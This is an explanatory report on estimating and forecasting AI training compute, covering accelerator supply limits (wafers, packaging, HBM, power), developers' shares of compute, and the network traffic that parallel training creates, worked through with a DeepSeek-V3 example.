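# How accelerator clusters and optical interconnects set the pace of training compute, and what that means for AI forecasts

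## What is being forecast, and the parts of an AI cluster

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models have improved fairly predictably as training compute has grown, so many forecasts of AI capabilities begin by projecting its growth. Developers train their largest models on clusters of accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic, so the links between accelerators partly determine how much of a cluster's capacity one training run can use. Copper carries signals over the shortest distances and optical fibre over longer ones, and manufacturers plan to move the optical parts much closer to the chips. Forecasters need to know how much such a change would shift their predicted dates.

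### Training compute and how to estimate it

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a chip performs per second. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the standard way to estimate training compute from hardware:

training compute = accelerators × peak FLOP/s per accelerator × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of the cluster's peak FLOP/s that the run achieves. It falls well below 100% because chips wait for data from their own memory and from other chips, and because hardware failures force runs to restart. *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts typical utilization for large runs at 30–50%. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for a language model.

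OpenAI has not published the hardware behind GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023, so any worked example rests on outside estimates. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on compute trends, uses a figure of about 24,000 A100s, the Nvidia accelerator of 2020, at 0.3e15 FLOP/s each (0.3e15 is 0.3 times a one with fifteen zeros). That makes 7.2e18 FLOP/s at peak. The run took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. For utilization there is only *GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial repost of leaked figures, which has 32–36%. With the middle of each range, 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and 34%, the estimate is:

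24,000 × 0.3e15 × 0.34 × 8.2e6 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

The essay's range for the chip count is 20,000 to 25,000. Taking the low end of every input gives 1.5e25 FLOP, and taking the high end gives 2.3e25. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25. The estimates may well go back to the same leaks, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would. Epoch AI's methods page describes its figure as based on secondhand reporting and puts it in the "Speculative" class, for which the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction. The upper bound seems too high, since 31 times the compute in the same number of days would have taken some 740,000 A100s, far more than any developer is likely to have had in 2022.

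Counting operations is more reliable when the developer has published the model's design. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP in total.

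Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can be used to check one method against the other. Epoch AI counts 3.8e25 FLOP for its training. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s, the successor to the A100, for 72 days. At a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s each, those chips could have performed 1e26 FLOP in that time. Utilization was therefore about 38%, within the usual range.

Differences in number format can distort comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's throughput. An H100, for example, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2e15 with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's database does not adjust for this, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can record twice the compute on the same hardware. The chip figures below are for 16-bit arithmetic.

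The other convention is that training compute normally means the final training run and excludes earlier experiments. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the total compute used to develop a model, including failed attempts and evaluation, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. A company therefore cannot use all its chips for one final run all year.

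### A cluster from the inside out

The compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, is at the center of an accelerator. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the parameters and intermediate results and feed them to the die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins memory and dies into a single package. One package can hold several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two, and its 2.5e15 FLOP/s covers both, so multiplying that figure by the number of dies gives twice the true capacity.

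Accelerators that share very fast links form a scale-up domain, which software can treat almost as one machine. Nvidia's version of these links is NVLink. According to the leaked description of GPT-4's training, NVLink joined the A100s in groups of eight. Nvidia's current rack design, the NVL72, joins 72 Blackwell packages.

The scale-out network connects the scale-up domains within a data center through switches and network cards. It is slower per chip than the links inside a domain, but it has to connect every rack, and a cluster of 400,000 Blackwell packages contains more than 5,500 NVL72 racks. Spending figures for accelerators usually leave this equipment out. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, for example, includes dies, memory, packaging and boards but no switches or network cards. For GPT-4 and a few other leading models, Cottier and colleagues put the network between servers at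 9–13% of development cost. At that share, doubling network spending raises development cost by roughly a tenth, which is offset if utilization rises from 35% to about 39%.

The outermost layer is the scale-across network, which links separate data centers so they can work on one training run. Its main advantage is that several sites can draw on more power than one. Epoch AI judged in a 2024 study that Google probably trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers.

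### Why the chips must exchange data

A large model does not fit on one accelerator. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, put GPT-4 at more than a trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up more than two terabytes, enough to fill at least 25 80-gigabyte A100s, and training needs several times that for its working data. So developers divide the model among chips, which pass intermediate results to one another as each token moves through the model. Developers also run many copies of the model in parallel on different text. After each batch of text, the copies have to combine their proposed adjustments to the parameters, or they would become different models. They repeat this exchange throughout a run that lasts months, and any part of it that does not overlap with arithmetic lowers utilization.

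How much time the exchange takes depends on the model and the cluster. *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025), a report written for Panmnesia, which sells interconnect technology, claims that communication between GPUs often dominates the running time at large scale. Llama's 38% is consistent with a lot of waiting, but it does not separate time lost to the network from time lost to memory and failures.

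Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which adds another kind of traffic. In an MoE model, many of the layers contain separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that work on a given token are the active parameters, while the total parameters include every expert. Only active parameters count in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with a trillion total and 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6e24 FLOP, a tenth of what it would need if every parameter worked on every token.

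The model does less arithmetic, but all trillion parameters must still be held in memory, and each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a blog post about running finished models, attributes much of the NVL72's advantage to this traffic, in which every GPU may need to send data to every other. Training an MoE model involves the same routing. An MoE model can therefore use relatively few FLOP and still place heavy demands on memory and links, which a forecast based only on training compute will miss.

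### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, meaning the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. An older Epoch AI analysis recommended a figure of fourfold to fivefold a year.

The compute used in the largest known training runs has grown a little more slowly since GPT-4. Epoch AI's highest estimate for a known run is about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 24 times the compute used for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so compute grew 3.9-fold a year between the two. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and developers now disclose so little that larger runs may be missing from the record.

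The growth had several sources. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for frontier models since 2018:

- the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year
- the FLOP/s of each chip grew 1.41-fold
- the length of the run grew 1.53-fold.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarizes the shares: more chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, better chips for 27% and longer runs for 33%. The three growth rates in Epoch AI's study multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured for training compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, since many models lack at least one of the figures. It left out utilization because only 22 models had an estimate, and those showed a rise of just 1.1-fold a year.

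More chips and better chips together account for 2.4-fold growth a year, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in the performance of leading AI supercomputers since 2019. Much of the rest of the growth in training compute came from longer runs, a source that Epoch AI expects to run out around 2027. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates faster hardware growth, 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. It compares GPT-4's cluster with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, so its rate reflects the very largest systems, one of which was unfinished when the essay appeared. The lower rate is better for forecasting the typical frontier cluster, though the higher one may be more accurate for the single largest run.

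### Months of trend growth

To compare a hardware improvement with a date, it helps to express the improvement as months of trend growth: the time that the usual growth of training compute would take to give the same gain. If compute grows fivefold in 12 months, a gain of factor g is worth

months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(5)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling comes to 5.2 months. The table works out other gains, and shows how the answer changes across Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate.

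| Gain in training compute | Months if the trend is 4× a year | Months if it is 5× | Months if it is 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1.5× | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 2× | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 5× | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| 10× | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |

If better links raise utilization from 35% to 40%, the gain is a factor of 1.14, equal to one month of growth in training compute. Even a rise from 40% to 100%, which no real cluster will reach, would equal less than seven months. Faster links therefore cannot change a forecast much by keeping today's clusters busier. They could matter more by preventing utilization from falling in much larger clusters, or by making room for models that would otherwise not fit.

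The fivefold trend already includes many years of improving chips and networks, so a new generation of links that arrives on the usual schedule is part of the trend, and adding its months to a forecast would count it twice. Only gains beyond the trend change a forecast date. The number of months a gain represents also depends on future growth. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a doubling would represent nine months. These are months of compute growth, which may not equal months of progress in what models can do.

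### From chip supply to capability dates

A forecast that starts from hardware requires a series of estimates, most of which depend on earlier ones. The forecaster first estimates how many accelerators manufacturers can deliver and how many of them one developer can use for a single run. The size of the cluster and the design of the model then determine how much data the network must carry. How long the chips wait for that data depends on the speed of the links and the year in which faster ones arrive in volume. The forecaster uses this waiting time to estimate utilization at that scale, and then the largest run that one site, or several sites together, can complete in the time available. The memory in a scale-up domain separately limits the size of the model. Finally, the forecaster needs a relation between training compute and capabilities to estimate, from the largest run possible in each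 year, when a given capability will arrive.

If four of these estimates are each uncertain by a factor of two, and their errors are independent, the result is uncertain by about a factor of four, which is equivalent to about ten months of growth at the trend rate.

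## Estimating how many accelerators will be available

An accelerator needs logic dies from a leading-edge factory, stacks of HBM, and a packaging line that joins them. It then needs a data center with enough electrical power to run it. Each of these inputs sets its own limit on supply:

accelerators per year = yearly supply of the input × share that goes to AI ÷ amount needed per accelerator

The forecaster estimates how many accelerators the supply of each input would allow and takes the lowest number. Because accelerators differ in speed, the total is more useful in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak FLOP/s. For example, in early 2024 Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, a slower chip for the Chinese market, which Epoch AI counts as only 21,000 H100e.

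### A worked count for 2025

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times the total a year earlier, so sales during 2025 came to about 13 million H100e.

Epoch AI has also estimated how many wafers went into the year's chips. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of about 600,000 wafers of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers of leading-edge logic. Dividing sales by wafers gives roughly 24 H100e per packaging wafer and 33 per logic wafer.

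If the four designers had bought every leading-edge logic wafer, they could have made enough logic for about 110 million H100e, but the packaging lines could have handled only about 15 million. The designers also took more than 90% of the HBM supply by value. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on production that year.

The estimate also has to allow for the time between making a chip and running it. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and packages them about eight weeks before. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install accelerators in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. For an accelerator to be running at the end of 2026, TSMC had to make its logic dies by about August, or by June if installation takes three months. Factory capacity that opens in the autumn is too late to increase the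 number of accelerators running by the end of that year.

### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge logic. When AI chips used only an eighth of it, their designers could get more capacity by outbidding phone and PC makers. That became much harder in 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin (the successor to Blackwell), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved to N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometer processes. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. These figures include the processors and network chips in AI servers.

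TSMC's N3 capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still fell short of demand, according to unnamed supply-chain sources in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In October TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that the gap between AI supply and demand was still large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). A supplier has reasons to overstate demand, but TSMC is also spending heavily to meet it, with a 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

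That money will take time to produce wafers, because TSMC has run out of cleanroom space and must build more before it can install machines. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected the company to fall short of demand for two years. TSMC's schedule, reported in UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), is roughly consistent with this. A second factory in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, an extra 3-nanometer factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and a second factory in Japan during 2028. Because packaging and installation take more time, even the Arizona wafers will hardly add to the number of running accelerators before 2028.

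Until then, most of the extra N3 wafers for AI have to come from other customers, mainly phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough to make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, if HBM and packaging were available for them. In *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected a Rubin to have six times the FLOP/s of an H100. At that speed, the extra GPUs would add about 4 million H100e, nearly a third of the total sold in 2025.

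AI will soon have little N3 capacity left to take from other products. Raising its share of N3 output from 60% to 86% gives it 1.4 times as many wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity, but going from 86% to 100% gives only 1.16 times as many. From 2028, growth in logic supply will depend mostly on new factories and on how fast AI designers move to the next process, N2. TSMC expects to more than double N2 capacity in 2027.

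### Packaging and memory

TSMC packages AI chips with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the logic dies and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. CoWoS was the most limiting input in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC can expand it faster than it can build logic factories. Capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. If TSMC added no more lines, the end-of-2025 rate would yield about 840,000 wafers in 2026, 40% more than were used for 2025's chips.

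Customers can also turn to packaging companies such as Amkor for some of the work, or to Intel's rival process, EMIB. TSMC still described CoWoS demand as strong in October 2026, but Chiam and colleagues think packaging is becoming less of a constraint. They point out that TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for logic wafers it cannot make.

The memory shortage is harder to fix. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out in May 2026 and that the shortage should last through 2027. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

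Part of the demand for HBM comes from newer accelerators carrying more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the version that follows Rubin, to have about four times as much as Rubin. The same supply of HBM would then be enough for only about a quarter as many accelerators, though each would be faster.

HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, so manufacturers could in principle shift capacity to it when phone sales fall. But a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times with the newest generation, HBM4. In one of Chiam and colleagues' scenarios, a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices frees DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. Converting that capacity would raise HBM supply by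 perhaps 20–27% of that year's demand. With a 10% fall, the low end of what they expect, the gain would be about 8–11%. Ordinary DRAM had also become so expensive by early 2026 that memory makers had little financial reason to switch.

Analysts disagree about which input is tightest. Chiam and colleagues say it is N3 and expect memory to become the main limit as soon as more wafers are available. In May, Epoch AI said it was memory and expected logic to become a serious limit later. The October reports support treating N3 as a limit now, while the evidence on HBM is several months older. For late 2026, the safest assumption is that both limit production, so increasing the supply of one would soon leave production limited by the other.

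Nvidia's product plans fit this reading. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe a chip that Nvidia acquired through its deal with the startup Groq and that is designed to run trained models. Samsung makes the chip on a 4-nanometer process, and it uses no HBM, so Nvidia can produce it without giving up any N3 wafers or memory. The chip could free some GPUs for training, but it cannot replace GPUs in a large training run.

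### Electrical power

Power limits how many accelerators can run, however many are sold. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.74 million H100e. That is about 1,100 watts per H100e, or 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. The ratio depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about which Nvidia chips OpenAI rents. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Dean estimates 1,000 watts per H100e for the H100, 680 for Blackwell and 550 for Rubin.

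Published power totals for AI chips often leave out much of the power that data centers need to run them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips draw more than 10 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that its power figures cover only the chips, and that a data center draws roughly twice as much once servers, networking and cooling are included. Data centers for all 15 million H100 equivalents would therefore need about 20 GW.

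Dean expected AI data centers to need 29 GW worldwide in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027, including 50 GW in the United States. That 50 GW would be under 4% of US generating capacity. But the national total is a poor guide to whether a given site can open, because the site needs a grid connection or power plant that can deliver hundreds of megawatts in one place.

Evidence on whether power is holding back accelerators in late 2026 is limited. UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that TSMC sent teams to the United States to inspect data-center construction and power supply, and that Wei said cloud providers were ready. Chiam and colleagues write that power was a main constraint earlier but that silicon has since replaced it. CoreWeave also probably could not have cut its installation time to weeks if its chips had been waiting for electricity. But TSMC and its customers both want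 to appear ready, and CoreWeave is only one company. This evidence also doesn't show how long new sites wait for a grid connection, which matters more for projections toward 2030. Chips look scarcer than power in 2026, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on wafers.

### From world supply to one developer

World supply becomes a forecast for one company through a simple identity:

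growth in a developer's compute = growth in chip production × improvement per chip × growth in the developer's share

In an April 2025 forecast, Dean estimated each term. He expected packaging and HBM capacity each to double every year, but divided that growth by 1.2 because manufacturing was becoming harder, so the total area of AI chips would grow about 1.65-fold a year. He expected FLOP/s per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. The leading developer's share would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

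Growth of 3.4-fold a year comes to a factor of 39 over the three years from December 2024 to December 2027, which Dean rounds to 40. He estimates that OpenAI, his example of a leading developer, had about 460,000 H100e in December 2024. At this rate it would have about 18 million in December 2027. Parts of *Compute Forecast* measure growth from March 2025 instead, which reduces the factor to 29 at the same annual rate.

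The terms of the identity also have to use the same unit. Dean counts chip area, so his second term is performance per unit of area. A Rubin package has 6 times the FLOP/s of an H100 but 2.4 times the silicon, so its performance per unit of area is only 2.5 times as high. A forecaster who multiplied growth in area by growth in performance per package would count the increase in package size twice and overstate the world's stock in 2027 by a factor of 2.4. Counting packages throughout is equally valid. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does this for the largest individual systems and finds that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold per year.

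A 2.25-fold increase was a reasonable guess for annual global growth because the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. The share term had less historical evidence to support it. Dean justified it by expecting AI developers' revenue to grow quickly enough for them to outbid other users of compute.

### The 2025 forecast against later figures

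Dean expected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold, of which about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. The forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million. He then expected the stock to double in 2025, but it tripled.

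Growth has continued at a similar pace. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with signs of a slowdown that were not statistically significant. If that rate holds to the end of 2026, the year's sales will be about 33 million H100e and the total sold about 53 million, with some 42 million running. Dean expected 40 million worldwide by then, which is about right for the number running but would be about four months too late for the total sold.

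The table shows the developers' shares. Dean gave shares for the end of 2024 and the end of 2027. The last column assumes steady growth between them and, like Dean's figures, compares the chips a developer uses with all the chips sold.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (90% interval) | Share of 20 million sold | Share on Dean's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 8.7% | 7.9% |
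| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 3.1% | 3.6% |

The columns agree more closely than such uncertain data would lead us to expect, since the intervals are far wider than the gaps between the columns. Still, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so its share grew 1.5-fold, as Dean had forecast. The leader's compute grew faster than the 3.4-fold he forecast because the world's stock also grew faster than he forecast.

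Power capacity provides a second check, although OpenAI is the only one of these developers that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In an internal memo, OpenAI estimated the capacity of Anthropic, a competitor, at 1.4 GW. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, Google DeepMind would have had about 1.7 GW and SpaceXAI about 0.7 GW. The DeepMind figure is especially rough because TPUs use different amounts of power from Nvidia's chips.

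OpenAI and Anthropic are each forecast to have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean roughly another fourfold increase in compute, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e. Dean's growth rate implies 5.3 million at that date, so OpenAI would be about three months ahead of his projection. His figure of 10 GW for the leading developer in December 2027 also looks attainable, since OpenAI plans for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year.

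Dean was wrong to think it very unlikely that wafers would limit AI chips before 2028. He expected AI to need at most about 40% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometer capacity by 2027. That may still prove right, but nearly every new accelerator needs the 3-nanometer process, N3, and chips such as Rubin can't be made on spare 5-nanometer wafers. He also expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold a year after 2027. That slowdown is more plausible because little N3 capacity will be left by then to take from other customers.

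A developer's share of the world's compute cannot keep growing either. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, so their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Once a developer's share stops growing, its compute grows only as fast as the world's, and on Dean's numbers the doubling time lengthens from 6.8 months to 10.3. If the leader goes one year without the 1.5-fold gain in share, its compute ends up about four months behind where 3.4-fold annual growth would have put it.

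### Common errors in the count

Each Blackwell package contains two dies, and its quoted FLOP/s covers both, so counting dies as packages doubles an estimate. Rack descriptions make this mistake easy. An NVL72 rack contains 144 Blackwell dies in 72 packages, while the planned Kyber rack has 144 GPUs, which Patel and colleagues count as four on each of 36 compute blades.

Mixing number formats can cause errors of a similar size. Epoch AI defines the H100e by peak 8-bit operations, so Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Dividing the TPU's 8-bit figure by the H100's 16-bit figure would wrongly give 4.6. Dean multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which for most chips gives nearly the same ratio as Epoch AI's method. The figures should also be for dense arithmetic, since manufacturers sometimes quote a higher rate that assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros.

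Orders, sales and running chips are also easy to confuse. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100e had been sold but only 12 to 16 million were running, entirely because of the time needed to install them. Orders are much further ahead of running chips than sales are. Anthropic signed contracts for several gigawatts with Amazon and Google in April 2026, but the capacity will arrive over several years, and the target for Amazon's Trainium chips in 2026 was 1 GW. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin by the autumn, but recognized no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

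Forecasters can't reliably infer who uses chips from who owns them. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and its other products need some of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. A forecaster who adds owners' figures to users' figures will count such a site twice. The deal also contradicted Dean's assumption that xAI would keep all its compute for itself.

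Most of the compute that a developer uses is unavailable for its largest training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, leaving about 0.9 million of its 1.74 million H100e for development. In 2024, most of the development share went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Dean guessed that a leading developer would devote 40% of its 2025 compute to training runs and half of that to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For OpenAI, pretraining would therefore get about 350,000 H100e, a fifth of the total. Several cloud companies supply this compute from different sites.

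## What a training run asks of the network

Engineers must divide the model and the training text among the accelerators in a run, and each way of dividing them creates different network traffic. Some of this traffic is so heavy and frequent that it has to stay inside a scale-up domain, while the rest can cross the slower scale-out network.

### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text in a forward pass, and a backward pass then calculates the gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each parameter. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways of dividing this work, which large runs combine.

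In data parallelism, copies of the model process different parts of the batch and add up their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. Adding up one number across N accelerators takes at least 2(N − 1) messages: N − 1 to carry the running total through every accelerator, and N − 1 to give the others the result. Each accelerator therefore receives 2(N − 1)/N numbers for every gradient it holds, or nearly two in a large cluster. The exchange happens once per step, and its size depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of text in the batch. Much of it can run while the backward pass is still calculating other gradients, so data parallelism works over the scale-out network.

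Tensor parallelism splits each layer's tables of parameters across accelerators. Each accelerator then computes only part of each sum, and an all-reduce must complete the sum before the next calculation can start. The model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. With a width of 7,168 and two bytes per number, each accelerator receives nearly 29 kilobytes per token in every layer of the forward pass, and as much again in the backward pass. The arithmetic has to wait for this traffic at every layer, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain.

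Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators a run of consecutive layers. A token's list of numbers crosses the network only where one group's layers end and the next group's begin. That is about 14 kilobytes in the forward pass and the same in the backward pass, light enough for the scale-out network. The larger cost is idle time, because the last group has nothing to do until some text has passed through all the others. If the batch passes through p groups in m pieces, the idle share is

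(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With 16 groups and 64 pieces, the groups are idle 19% of the time. Giving each group two separate blocks of layers cuts this to 10% but roughly doubles the traffic. A newer schedule can in theory fill all the idle time with gradient computation, but it needs more memory.

Expert parallelism places an MoE model's experts on different accelerators, so every MoE layer needs two exchanges: the dispatch, which sends tokens to their experts, and the combine, which returns the results. If N accelerators share the experts, each sends this many numbers in one dispatch:

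tokens × experts per token × width × (N − 1) ÷ N

The volume hardly grows as N increases, but a larger group may extend beyond the scale-up domain and have to use slower links. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an Nvidia report on training software, advises developers to keep expert and tensor traffic within NVLink and to use pipeline parallelism when a model must span racks. Runs on very long documents add context parallelism, which divides each document among accelerators.

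Mixing the methods requires less traffic than relying on one of them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, for a large model without experts, traffic is lowest when the size of tensor groups grows with the square root of the number of accelerators, and the numbers of model copies and pipeline groups each grow with its fourth root. A cluster 16 times as large would then use tensor groups four times as large. Since tensor traffic needs the fastest links, scale-up domains would ideally grow along with clusters.

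### A worked example

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a convenient example because its design is public and Nvidia uses it as a benchmark. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Of those layers, 58 contain experts, and each of the 58 sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth counting both directions, or 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way. Its scale-out link, which connects it to GPUs in other racks, carries 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s. A GPU therefore has nine times as much bandwidth within its rack as it has to other racks.

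Suppose 1,024 of these GPUs train the model on batches of 16,384 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, for a total of about 67 million tokens per batch. Each copy of the model occupies 64 GPUs in one rack, so there are 16 copies. Each GPU handles 16 sequences per step. Expert traffic stays on NVLink, and only gradients leave the rack.

Nvidia reports that 256 GB300s trained this model at 1,648 TFLOP/s each (a TFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s) and that going to 1,024 GPUs preserved 98.5% of that speed. Nvidia's benchmarks count about 2.6e11 FLOP per token, slightly more than 6 × active parameters, which leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another. A step therefore takes

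65,536 tokens × 2.6e11 FLOP ÷ 1.62e15 FLOP/s ≈ 10.5 seconds

For the gradients, assume that the 64 GPUs share the parameters evenly, with 10.5 billion each. At two bytes per gradient, each GPU has 21 GB to combine with its counterparts in the other 15 copies:

21 GB × 2 × 15/16 ≈ 39 GB, or 0.39 seconds at 100 GB/s

Using four bytes per gradient would double the gradient total, so developers have reason to use shorter numbers where training remains stable.

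The expert traffic is much larger. With one byte per number in the dispatch and two in the combine, each GPU sends this much for one sequence in one layer of the forward pass:

4,096 × 8 × 7,168 × 63/64 × 3 bytes ≈ 694 megabytes

NVLink carries that traffic in 0.77 milliseconds, while the scale-out link would need 6.9 milliseconds. The GPU spends about 3.6 milliseconds on the layer's forward pass, so the transfer can fit within the computation time on NVLink but not on the scale-out network. Across all layers, both passes and 16 sequences, each GPU sends 1.3 terabytes per step, 33 times as much as it sends for the gradients.

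The next table spreads the same model and batch over more GPUs, assuming that each GPU keeps its speed.

| GPUs | Step time without waiting | Gradients on the scale-out network | Expert traffic on NVLink | Expert traffic if it used the scale-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.5 s | 0.39 s | 1.4 s | 12.9 s |
| 4,096 | 2.6 s | 0.41 s | 0.36 s | 3.2 s |
| 16,384 | 0.66 s | 0.42 s | 0.09 s | 0.8 s |

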